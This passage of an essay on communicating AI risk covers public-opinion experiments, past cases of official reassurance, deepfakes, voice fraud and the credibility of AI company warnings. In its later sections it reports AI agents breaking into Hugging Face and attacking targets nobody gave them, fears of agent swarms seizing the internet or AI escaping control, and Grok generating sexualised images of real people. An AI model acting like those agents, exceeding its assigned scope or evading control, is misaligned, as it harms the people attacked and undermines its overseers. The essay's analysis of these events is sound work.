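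The headlines about human extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't make people consistently less worried about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had seen them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that only just missed significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

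This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make the public forget about scams and fakes, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. Many of them worry about the attention of lawmakers, journalists and funders, who have limited time and budgets and can't deal with two dangers as easily as an individual can worry about both. Lawson's claim that warnings of technological doom distracted the United States from terrorism was also about officials. Hoes and Gilardi's main results also concern what people believed, and people can worry about a harm while thinking there is no point in doing anything about it.

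### The argument about inevitability

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for companies to slow development of the most advanced AI. He used the break-in at Hugging Face as an example. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

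Ciaran Martin, the former British cybersecurity chief, called this "a thought experiment masquerading as an evidence-based warning", according to Brenner (2026) in *AI Security Risks*. Martin pointed out that Amodei hadn't explained how one swarm could seize and hold so many different systems. The scenario required thirty years of defences to fail, including barriers between parts of a network, software that detects intruders and teams that dismantle botnets. Martin also objected to heads of AI companies framing dangerous behaviour by AI as inevitable, Johnson (2026) reported in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*.

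Other security experts made points similar to Johnson's. Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official, said that "we should not accept harmful AI behavior as inevitable or unmanageable". He wanted companies to monitor their agents, limit their permissions and look for unusual activity. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne complained that people were using cybersecurity as an excuse for arguments about doom when businesses should have been strengthening their systems.

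Most of this dispute is about AI systems acting on their own, but a criminal using a swarm of agents would face many of the same defences. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, made the narrower claim that Anthropic's best models could not copy themselves and run elsewhere, because they need machines that exist only in data centres. That is no reassurance about misuse, since a criminal can use a model through an ordinary account.

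The experts' claim that known controls work is a statement about efficacy, and it is probably the right one to make to a company's security staff. It rests mostly on professional judgement, though. Guerrero-Saade and Hartman both work for firms in the security business, and the agents at Hugging Face did get in. Hartman would answer that the companies hadn't used the controls properly. That is plausible, but controls that companies often fail to use are less reassuring than they sound. Households can do almost nothing with advice about network barriers.

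Calling Amodei's essay fatalistic is not quite fair, because he proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, common safety standards and international cooperation, which would be pointless if he thought the disaster unavoidable. In Witte's terms, he gave governments and rival companies both a threat and a way to respond to it. Ordinary readers got the same threat but could only press others to act.

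Critics of such warnings make several complaints that are easily confused. Brenner's concerns credibility, because exaggeration makes the larger warning easy to dismiss. Guerrero-Saade's concerns attention. Johnson calls the argument that AI will hack everything and then kill everyone a "fatalistic narrative", which describes the argument rather than its effect on people who hear it. They may become fatalists, but they may also reject the argument or get angry enough to write to their representative.

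The experiments on AI messages give some reason to expect political demands as well as resignation. The alarming article that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch showed participants increased support for restricting online speech, which people who thought the harm unavoidable would have had little reason to want. But governments would impose those restrictions, so the same readers might still have felt helpless to protect themselves. An experiment of this kind could easily include Turow's two questions, reworded to ask whether people want to protect themselves from AI fraud and whether they have accepted that they can't.

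## When reassurance or silence proves wrong

Officials who fear that a warning will leave people helpless may play the danger down or say nothing. If the danger is real, people skip precautions they would otherwise have taken, and governments put money and staff into other problems because nobody is pressing them about this one. When people learn of the danger, they are less likely to believe the source next time, even if it is right. That loss of trust is the future cost of a miss, m in the threshold formula.

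False reassurance probably damages trust more than silence does, because people can quote it back to the agency, whereas an agency that said nothing about a new fraud can claim it didn't know. The immediate harm may be the same, though, since a family that has never heard of voice cloning is as exposed as one that an official told not to worry.

### The fear of panic

During the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the power company's representatives failed to tell the public, and even government officials, how serious the situation was. The sociologist Clarke (2002) writes in *Panic* that they were trying to "ease the level of panic and concern". Officials also fear blame for a false alarm. Quiggin's Y2K officials were safest when they recommended repairing everything, but a mayor who evacuates a town has to answer for the closed shops if nothing happens, and can usually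 avoid blame by waiting. Other officials want to protect an industry.

The fear of panic is the easiest of these motives to check, because sociologists have studied disasters for decades. Clarke concludes that people often feel terror but rarely lose control or trample others to save themselves. His best example is a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky in 1977, which killed 165 people. About 1,200 were in the most dangerous room, and most at first queued calmly at two side exits. Some screamed, pushed and jumped over tables when the smoke and flames came in, but Clarke thinks that panic probably caused none of the deaths. More people would have escaped if they had felt urgency sooner.

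Clarke admits that nobody has the statistics to show how rare panic is. He relies partly on E. L. Quarantelli, a founder of the Disaster Research Center, who said he could recall only a very few marginal cases of panic in nearly 700 field studies. That is one researcher's memory, but he probably wouldn't have overlooked something common.

Expecting the public to panic can do harm. *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making*, a review of earlier research, describes authorities who expected panic and so restricted information, postponed warnings or concealed the scale of a disaster. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) argued that people in power can cause panic and can panic themselves, although they called their argument "evocative, not definitive". Withholding information may also cause the disorder that officials are trying to avoid. *Mass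 Casualty Decontamination in a Chemical or Radiological/ Nuclear Incident* reports that in small incidents involving hazardous substances, people have refused decontamination when nobody explained why they needed it.

These researchers define panic narrowly, as reckless flight, but officials often mean something else, such as the run on the banks that Alan Greenspan, the head of the US central bank, worried about before 2000. Joining a bank run may be sensible if other people are withdrawing their money, so we can learn little about bank runs from research on fires and earthquakes. Fear of panic is therefore a poor reason to keep quiet about copied voices, since people don't flee recklessly when they learn of a phone scam. It is a better reason to choose words carefully when a warning concerns the safety of banks. Bitcoin's fall after the NSA's warning about encryption was a small example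 of this financial risk.

### British beef

In 1986 British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which destroys the brains of cattle. In 1989 a government working party of scientists judged the risk to people remote, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. Later that year the government banned from human food the organs most likely to carry the infection, such as the brain and spinal cord.

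Ministers and officials kept telling the public that beef was safe. In May 1990, after a pet cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. According to Driver (2000), in *BSE*, the Meat and Livestock Commission, the industry's promotional body, made inaccurate statements that year implying that the existing precautions had been unnecessary, and in 1995 ran an advertising campaign full of exaggeration.

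On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably passed to humans. The European Union banned exports of British beef within days. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* reported that the human form of the disease had killed 77 people by October 2000, and the British total later reached 178. Nobody can say how many of the victims would have lived if officials had spoken differently, because the disease takes years to appear and some presumably caught it before anyone had identified BSE.

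The official BSE Inquiry (2000) concluded that the government had not lied, but had believed the risk was remote and had been "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction". The inquiry nevertheless called the campaign of reassurance a mistake, and found that people felt betrayed when the truth came out. According to the Los Angeles Times, the government also wanted to protect beef exports. If so, the campaign did not achieve that aim, since the export market closed anyway.

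The inquiry also found that officials had not told the people who carried out and enforced the precautions that there might be a risk to humans. The ban works only if slaughterhouse workers remove the spinal cord completely, and a worker who keeps hearing that beef is perfectly safe has little reason to be thorough. Reassurance aimed at shoppers can therefore make precautions less effective.

On the evidence of 1989, "remote" may have been a fair estimate of how likely the harm was. But its severity was understated, because the public heard much more about the low probability than about the working party's second sentence. Under the cost-loss rule, even a remote chance of a fatal brain disease could justify a warning, since a family could easily give up cheap mince. Officials could have repeated both parts of what the scientists had told them without telling anyone to stop eating beef.

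### The L'Aquila earthquake

Small earthquakes began around L'Aquila, in central Italy, in January 2009 and continued for months. EPS News' *The L'Aquila sentences* (2015) recounts that a local man who was not a scientist started issuing earthquake predictions. Seismologists can't predict the date of an earthquake, but they know that a run of small ones makes a large one more likely for a while. Even then, the chance on any given day usually stays well below 1%.

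A government committee of experts met in L'Aquila, Italy, on 31 March 2009. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, told a television interviewer that there was "no danger" and agreed that people should relax with a glass of wine. Early on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

Some survivors said the reassurance had led relatives to stay in their stone houses instead of camping outside, the local custom after tremors, according to KQED. Prosecutors charged six experts and De Bernardinis with manslaughter over 29 of the deaths. They accused the seven of assessing the risk inadequately and falsely reassuring the public, Eos explained, though many foreign scientists thought the trial was about failing to predict an earthquake. In 2012 a judge, Marco Billi, sentenced all seven to six years in prison. In his 943-page reasoning,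 he described their "conscious and uncritical" part in a "media operation" that De Bernardinis's superior had ordered, Physics World reported.

In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists who had advised De Bernardinis, the official who had reassured the public, and cut his sentence to two years. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reported that the judges cleared him over 16 of the deaths but not the other 13. A year later the Supreme Court upheld both the six acquittals and his conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

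The evidence in 2009 didn't justify evacuating L'Aquila. The chance of a large earthquake was below 1% a day, so emptying the city for weeks would have been very expensive and probably unnecessary. But a night in the car is a small inconvenience, and a family in an old stone building could be killed if it collapsed. Telling residents there was "no danger" took the decision to leave home away from people whose own thresholds were much lower than the government's. Officials could truthfully have said that a large earthquake was unlikely but more likely than usual, that nobody could rule it out, and that people in weak buildings might reasonably choose to sleep elsewhere.

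The officials also had to deal with a false alarm, as the amateur's predictions were frightening people. They had good grounds for saying that he couldn't know when an earthquake would come, but they wrongly treated that as evidence that one wouldn't. It is easy to make a similar mistake with AI. Showing that a forecast of an AI catastrophe within months is baseless does not show that the next few months are safe.

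### Masks in early 2020

On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told people on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks were "NOT effective" in preventing the general public from catching the coronavirus, and that a shortage would put health workers at risk. Many readers found it odd that masks would protect health workers but not the public.

Both claims had some basis. Hospitals were short of masks, and earlier trials of masks in the community had mostly found little or no protection against influenza. But those results didn't rule out a benefit, and nobody had tested masks against the new virus. By the end of March the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was saying that as many as a quarter of infected people might have no symptoms, which strengthened the case for wearing masks to protect others. On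 3 April the CDC advised people to cover their faces in public where they could not keep their distance. In June the World Health Organization gave similar advice for areas with widespread infection. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known adviser on the disease, said that month that the shortage had been one reason for the original advice.

Later trials found that the benefit of masks was modest or uncertain. In Denmark, 1.8% of people advised to wear surgical masks caught the virus, compared with 2.1% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. In Bangladesh, a campaign that raised mask-wearing in villages from 13% to 42% cut confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9%. The February advice was therefore probably not a large medical error, but Adams was wrong to sound so certain. He could have said that nobody knew how much masks would help the public and that nurses needed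 them first.

Many people still cite the reversal as a reason to distrust health officials, although it's impossible to separate its effect from everything else that angered people during the pandemic. The officials had also gained less than they hoped, since telling people that nurses urgently need a product is likely to make them want it too.

### Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports preregistered experiments on what an agency gains and loses by being open. The experiments included more than 13,000 people, half American and half Danish. Some participants read vague, reassuring statements about a COVID-19 vaccine, while others read specific statements that disclosed either good or bad features.

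Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* reports that people who read open accounts of a vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to be vaccinated but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance didn't raise willingness either, and it lowered trust and made people more inclined to accept conspiracy theories. Openness about neutral or positive facts increased support for the vaccine. Petersen argues that vague information makes people suspect the authorities are hiding something. He adds that officials can still answer hesitancy caused by openness, because it is based on reasons.

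The officials who reassured Britain about beef assumed that they were giving up some later trust to keep people calm at the time. In Petersen and colleagues' experiments, vague reassurance about a vaccine reduced trust in the people who gave it and brought them no benefit. An official who is open still faces a trade-off, because some people will turn down the vaccine, and some of them may die of the disease.

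Stating the good news precisely and leaving out the bad works only until the bad news comes out. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) gave 328 British adults a government announcement about vaccine effectiveness that sounded either certain or uncertain, then showed them conflicting information. Trust in the government and intention to get vaccinated each fell by about a third of a standard deviation more among those who had read the certain version. Stedtnitz and colleagues ran a similar two-stage experiment on 2,165 people in December 2020. Giving a range for a hypothetical vaccine's safety and effectiveness did not put people off at first, and it partly protected their confidence when the results turned out worse than expected but within the range.

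These two experiments suggest that admitting uncertainty does little harm, while Petersen and colleagues found that openness has a downside. The results probably differ because people learned different things. "Between 60% and 80% effective" shows that the figure is approximate, whereas a known side effect is a reason to refuse.

Suppose that disclosing a vaccine's side effect deters 3 people in 100 from taking it, and that if the authorities hide the side effect and someone finds out, 10 in 100 will refuse the next vaccine. If the two vaccines matter equally, openness is better whenever the chance of discovery is above 30%. These numbers are invented, and the experiments can't provide real ones because they measured trust within a single survey, while the next emergency may be years away. The official deciding today may have left by then, so a successor would face the loss of trust. That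 is probably one reason officials choose reassurance even when openness would be better by this calculation.

Some people say that poor communication had this kind of lasting effect. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of that group felt key information had been missing. People who already distrust a vaccine may blame scientists and politicians for doubts they had anyway, so the survey can't show what caused them.

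### Sexual deepfakes

Commentators on AI fakery have worried most loudly about elections, but women and children have borne much of the harm. In 2019, before the forecasts of election "Armageddon", the company Deeptrace found that 96% of the deepfake videos it could locate online were non-consensual pornography.

In 2024 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and gets them removed, confirmed 245 reports of AI-made child abuse material. That same year, Alan Turing Institute researchers found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the researchers looked only for fakes that had spread widely. In 2025 the IWF counted 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse, up from 13 in 2024. Some of that increase may reflect where its analysts looked, but hardly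 all of it.

Most victims never appear in such counts. In February 2026 UNICEF, the UN children's agency, estimated from surveys in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children had had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the previous year. In some of those countries the figure was about one child in 25. Children may guess wrongly about what others have done with their pictures, but many victims never find out.

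The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than a million reports connected with AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. Most came from Amazon, which had found abuse images while checking data collected for training AI models. Those reports are poor evidence of how many people were using AI to make new images, so a warning that quoted the total without explaining this would overstate the misuse.

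In late December 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, began asking Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate doesn't distinguish real people from invented ones or account for consent. On 9 January 2026, X limited image-making on the site to paying users. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and on 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. Two days later, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

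Musk wrote on 14 January that he was aware of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. The IWF had already reported finding topless images of girls aged about 11 to 13 that users of a dark-web forum said they had made with Grok. Musk may not have known this, and most of the images in the campaign group's estimate showed people in underwear or swimwear, so his statement may have been literally true. Even so, it made the problem seem much smaller than the evidence then suggested, and Musk had a commercial interest in the product.

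It's harder to show that officials understated sexual deepfakes. The FBI warned in June 2023 that criminals were turning ordinary photographs into sexual images to harass and extort people. In May 2025 the US Congress passed a law that requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a victim's request, but it had passed no law on election deepfakes by the end of that year. Lawmakers got their priorities about right, and the failure was mostly that sexual deepfakes got too little public attention. Someone who learned about deepfakes from election coverage would have concluded that the danger was to voters, and a parent could easily have missed that their daughter was at risk.

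### Voice fraud

Fraud with copied voices is even harder to count, because a victim may never learn that the voice was artificial. The FBI received about 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $900 million, out of almost $21 billion lost to all internet crime. The AI figures cover every use of the technology, including fake investment schemes, so copied voices account for only part of them. They also depend on victims' judgment, since a victim may report a copied voice as an ordinary scam or mistake a good human mimic for AI.

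AI accounts for about 4% of reported fraud losses, so a warning that most scams now use it would overstate the case, but the true share could be several times higher. The FBI and the US consumer protection agency had both warned about copied voices by the end of 2024, so the risk was public here too. The problem is better described as under-reporting than as secrecy, and it matters because police forces and banks assign staff partly according to what victims report.

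The remedies differ as well. A household can protect itself against a copied voice by agreeing on a secret word, so wider publicity would do some direct good. A teenager can do almost nothing to stop a classmate from misusing her school photograph, but she can get help afterwards. In Britain, the Report Remove service, run by the IWF and Childline, lets under-18s ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken off the internet, and Take It Down offers a similar service in the United States. A warning that names these services gives her something to do, while one that only describes what the software can produce may make her more ashamed and less likely to tell anyone.

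## Warnings from companies that profit from AI

Musk sells Grok, so people had reason to discount his statement that he knew of no naked images of minors made with it. Warnings from AI companies also deserve skepticism, because the companies may gain from being believed. But it is harder to tell whether their interests lead them to overstate or understate the risks.

Alarming warnings about AI can benefit the companies that build it. A model that can supposedly break into any computer sounds worth buying, especially to a bank that wants to find its weak points before criminals do. Warnings can also lead to rules that hurt rivals. A law that requires months of testing is a nuisance to a company with a large safety staff, but it could put a small competitor out of business. And if everybody slows down, the company in the lead keeps its lead.

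But a company that admits criminals used its model to attack hospitals may face lawsuits, stricter regulation and a lower share price. When companies sell shares in the United States, however, investors can sue them for leaving an important risk out of the sale documents, so those documents tend to list every risk their lawyers can identify. These warnings protect the company whether or not its executives believe them.

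If companies followed only these interests, they would exaggerate what their products might do one day and play down what people had already done with them. Musk's remark fits that pattern. Anthropic's study of accounts it had banned fits less well because it reported misuse by the company's own customers, although it also showed the company catching them.

### How much to discount

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. How much a warning should change her estimate depends on how often the source would warn if the model were dangerous and how often it would warn if it weren't. The warning rates below are invented, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

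| Source | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing at stake | 80% | 5% | 64% | 2% |
| Gains from alarm | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Loses by warning | 40% | 1% | 82% | 6% |

A source that gains from alarm would often warn whether or not the risk was serious, so its warning does little to change a reader's mind. When a source stands to lose by warning, its warnings are more convincing than a neutral source's, but its silence is little reassurance. An AI company may both gain and lose by warning, so the reader has to guess which interest is stronger for each claim.

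Even in the second row, the warning doesn't lower her estimate. A self-serving warning is weak evidence of danger rather than evidence of safety, and much of the argument about AI companies depends on whether people recognize the difference.

### The charge that alarm is marketing

Kayser-Bril (2026) wrote *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated decisions. He argues that AI executives talk up future catastrophes, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies building the technology can control it. He contrasts them with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer every finding about smoking with a call for more research, and with the nuclear industry, which he says always played down its own risks.

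Kayser-Bril's best evidence is that some executives, including Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and, according to him, none of them observed it. His claim about the effect on politicians is weaker. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the industry's language about extinction in September 2023 and pushed to water down the EU's AI law some months later, but the sequence doesn't show that the first caused the second. He thinks a secret plan is unlikely, and that the executives more probably saw that the story worked and kept telling it.

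In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport complains that journalists took Anthropic at its word about the model's hacking skill. He concludes that people should "almost entirely discount" what AI companies claim until someone independent has checked it. He quotes the commentator Mo Bitar, who likened Anthropic's launches to Apple's, except that "the product is existential dread". Sceptics' claims also need checking. A reader of Newport's post objected that one test he relied on had given small models the faulty piece of code, often with hints.

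On the American left, the same suspicion is called "criti-hype", a term the scholar Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the people selling it. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, accepts that this happens and agrees that failed predictions of doom, from overpopulation to microscopic black holes, make suspicion reasonable. But he points out that the fable of the boy who cried wolf has a real wolf in it, and that some of the people giving warnings have no AI to sell. One is Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who is worried about banks' computer systems.

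Phillips has the stronger argument on logic, since studying a company's motives can't show whether its model helps criminals. But Newport's advice is still useful to listeners who have no time to examine the evidence. They need a rule for the meantime, and giving little weight to a company's unsupported word is a sensible one. They would be wrong, however, to treat the company's interest as settling whether its warning is true.

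### GPT-2

The habit of withholding a model for fear of misuse goes back to 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue any text a user typed in. Its researchers wrote two sentences about unicorns in a remote Andean valley, and GPT-2 continued them as a news report with a named biologist and quotations. It often repeated itself or wandered off the subject, and it sometimes described fires burning under water, as *阿莫迪* (2026), a profile of Amodei on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, recalls. Amodei worked at OpenAI then and helped create GPT-2.

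OpenAI released a small version of its language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. It called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. *Wired* claimed in its headline that the program was too dangerous to make public, which is how people remember the episode.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica of the full model that they had trained using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

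Many researchers concluded that the company was seeking publicity. Anima Anandkumar, then at Nvidia, accused it of spreading fear and making its results impossible for other scientists to reproduce. Its defenders replied that companies should practise holding models back before a really dangerous one came along.

The preparedness paradox doesn't help OpenAI much here. OpenAI's caution can't explain the lack of misuse after August, when anyone could download the copy, although three months is a short trial. On the evidence of 2019, the company was probably right about the kind of harm and wrong about how soon it would come. The Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent reporters and news stories did what it had feared, seven years later and with a far better model. The nine-month delay did the public very little harm, so the decision was defensible. The decision also gave sceptics a precedent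 to cite whenever a company holds a model back.

### The withdrawn ransomware paper

Companies that sell protection also gain when attackers look formidable. In April 2025, two researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two employees of Safe Security, a cybersecurity company, published the working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). It covered 2,811 attacks in 2023 and 2024 that used ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and linked 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to AI.

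The figure comes from a table of eight criminal groups that the paper labels AI-enabled. Their attacks, from LockBit's 815 down to FunkSec's 74, add up to exactly 2,272. So the paper counted every attack by a labelled group, whether or not anyone had found AI in that attack, and its title and summary then described all of them as AI-driven.

The AI labels were doubtful too. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the table cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash" AI-driven attacks in 2025, a forecast about a later year. For LockBit and three other large groups, it cites general government advisories. Only FunkSec's reference has a title describing the group as AI-powered, and FunkSec carried out 2.6% of the attacks. Elsewhere, Siegel and colleagues gave WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, but both date from 2017 and neither used AI to spread.

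The MIT research group behind the paper repeated the 80% figure in CAMS's *Newsletter #59* (2025). That September the trade press was still repeating it, and Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, assured readers that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Then the security researchers Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins ridiculed it, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT took the paper off its website and promised a revised version, as Techzine reported in *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

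Beaumont's own claim went further than his evidence. In a passage that *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* reproduces, he wrote that firms called in after attacks still find that attackers got in by the usual methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, and that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". That is good evidence that AI wasn't giving attackers new ways in, but little evidence of whether they used AI to write the malicious software or the email that stole the password.

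This warning overstated how much AI adds. A security manager who believed it might have bought AI-based defences before fixing the passwords. MIT's name probably made things worse, because readers had less reason to discount a figure from a university than one from a vendor.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and insisted that this was "not a marketing stunt", according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making models behave as intended (alignment science), replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's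 *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

Four days later, Amodei published his essay on slowing down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said they agreed. Musk also agreed, a few days after dismissing the extinction warning as a "psy op". More than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

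These warnings were almost entirely about risks other than misuse. Coxon feared that AI systems would escape control, and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10%. Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was starting to build its own successors and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had given them. He mentioned cyberattacks and bioterrorism by people only in a list of the technology's risks. Anthropic made its misuse claims in a separate report the same month, describing how it had blocked customers who tried to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*).

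The evidence for one claim only partly supports the other. If agents can break into a company unprompted, a criminal could presumably direct similar agents to do the same, so the break-in is also evidence about misuse. But the odds of human extinction have no bearing on how many people will use AI for fraud next year. The 10% estimate is also uncertain. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, called it not unreasonable but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University told ABC News that extinction got more media hype than its likelihood deserved. A reader who agrees with Das may well treat both warnings the same way, but that agreement alone is no reason to doubt Anthropic's report on its banned customers.

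The timing invited suspicion because Anthropic was preparing to go public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. He was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, and objected mainly to letting the industry police itself. Another Chinese commentary, 凤凰网's *阿莫迪的响指* (2026), noted that Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed to about 8% in July. It suggested that a leading company might ask for a slowdown because the danger is real or because it wants to keep its lead, and suspected that both were true. Samrat X and Sharma reached the same view.

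Anthropic sold its shares on 19 November at $83 each and raised about $81 billion, the largest sale of its kind. Two months of talk about catastrophe had evidently not scared investors off. That fits the charge that alarm is good for business, but the company's yearly revenue had also grown about sevenfold since the end of 2025, which could explain the demand. Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the essay.

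### What is costly to fake

Listeners can look for actions that a source wouldn't find worthwhile unless it believed its own warning. In the terms of the table, such an action makes false warnings rarer without making true ones much rarer. The economist Michael Spence set out this idea in 1973 for job applicants. Employers can learn something from a degree only if weak candidates find it harder to get. Expense alone isn't enough, since an advertising campaign is just as expensive for a source that doesn't believe the warning.

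Giving up revenue can meet that condition. A company that delays a model loses sales, and it has less reason to accept that loss if it made the danger up. GPT-2 was a weak signal, because OpenAI had no plan to sell it and got a great deal of attention for withholding it. Altman's signal was not much stronger. In September he said that "given everything happening with safety" OpenAI would not sell shares in 2026, but *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that the company was already leaning towards a delay in June, when SpaceX's newly listed shares had jumped and then tumbled. A chief executive who was only waiting for a better market would have made the same announcement.

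Amodei has a better case. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he disclosed on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

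If the delay was what he says, it was expensive. But outsiders can't see the original schedule, and one purpose of the delay was to protect the model's files from theft, which a company with no interest in safety would also want to do. He announced it less than two weeks after the share sale, too late to affect the price investors paid. A later fall in the share price would still have hurt Anthropic's staff and founders.

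Coxon's resignation is the clearest costly signal here. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He could therefore no longer gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", as he put it, and he still owned shares in OpenAI, which he was also attacking. Le Recul's *Anthropic veut ralentir l'IA* (2026), an article on a small French site, says that a public relations agency was placing his interviews the next day, although he claimed to have worked with no one. If so, he was not fully open about the help he had, but he had still given up the shares.

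What Coxon gave up by resigning shows that he meant his warning, but he could still be wrong. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, and that he worried a company under pressure would cut corners in future. He offered no particular evidence about misuse. His resignation should therefore sway listeners who suspected him of selling something, but hardly affect those who doubted that he could know.

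Evidence that outsiders can examine is more useful because it helps them judge the danger as well as the speaker. GPT-2's release eventually met this standard fairly well, since researchers could study the smaller versions while they waited for the full model. The ransomware paper also printed the table that let critics challenge it in detail. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the Hugging Face break-in, so readers don't have to rely on OpenAI's word that it happened. ABC News reports that OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards for the test, which makes the incident less alarming as a guide to products on sale.

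Outsiders can't test Amodei's forecast about a swarm of agents seizing the internet until its deadline in September 2027. Anthropic's misuse reports are also hard to check, because they rest on customers' private conversations. Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and by late November some had started work. They could in principle confirm the delay, and perhaps some of the misuse findings, but the company still decides which evaluators get access.

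### Whom people believe

Surveys suggest that people start out wary of AI companies. In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans whom they trusted to develop AI. University researchers and the US military ranked highest, each trusted by about half, and Facebook ranked last. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, almost six in ten Americans had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, as did more than half of the AI experts Pew surveyed. These surveys measured trust in the companies' conduct rather than in their warnings, and someone who thinks a company is reckless may be more likely to believe it when it says its product is dangerous.

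An older experiment, reported in 1966 by the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, bears more directly on belief. School pupils were given an argument about the power of the courts, attributed either to a prosecutor or to a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but when he argued for stronger ones he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor. People seem to give extra weight to a speaker who argues against his own interest, much as they should according to the third row of the table.

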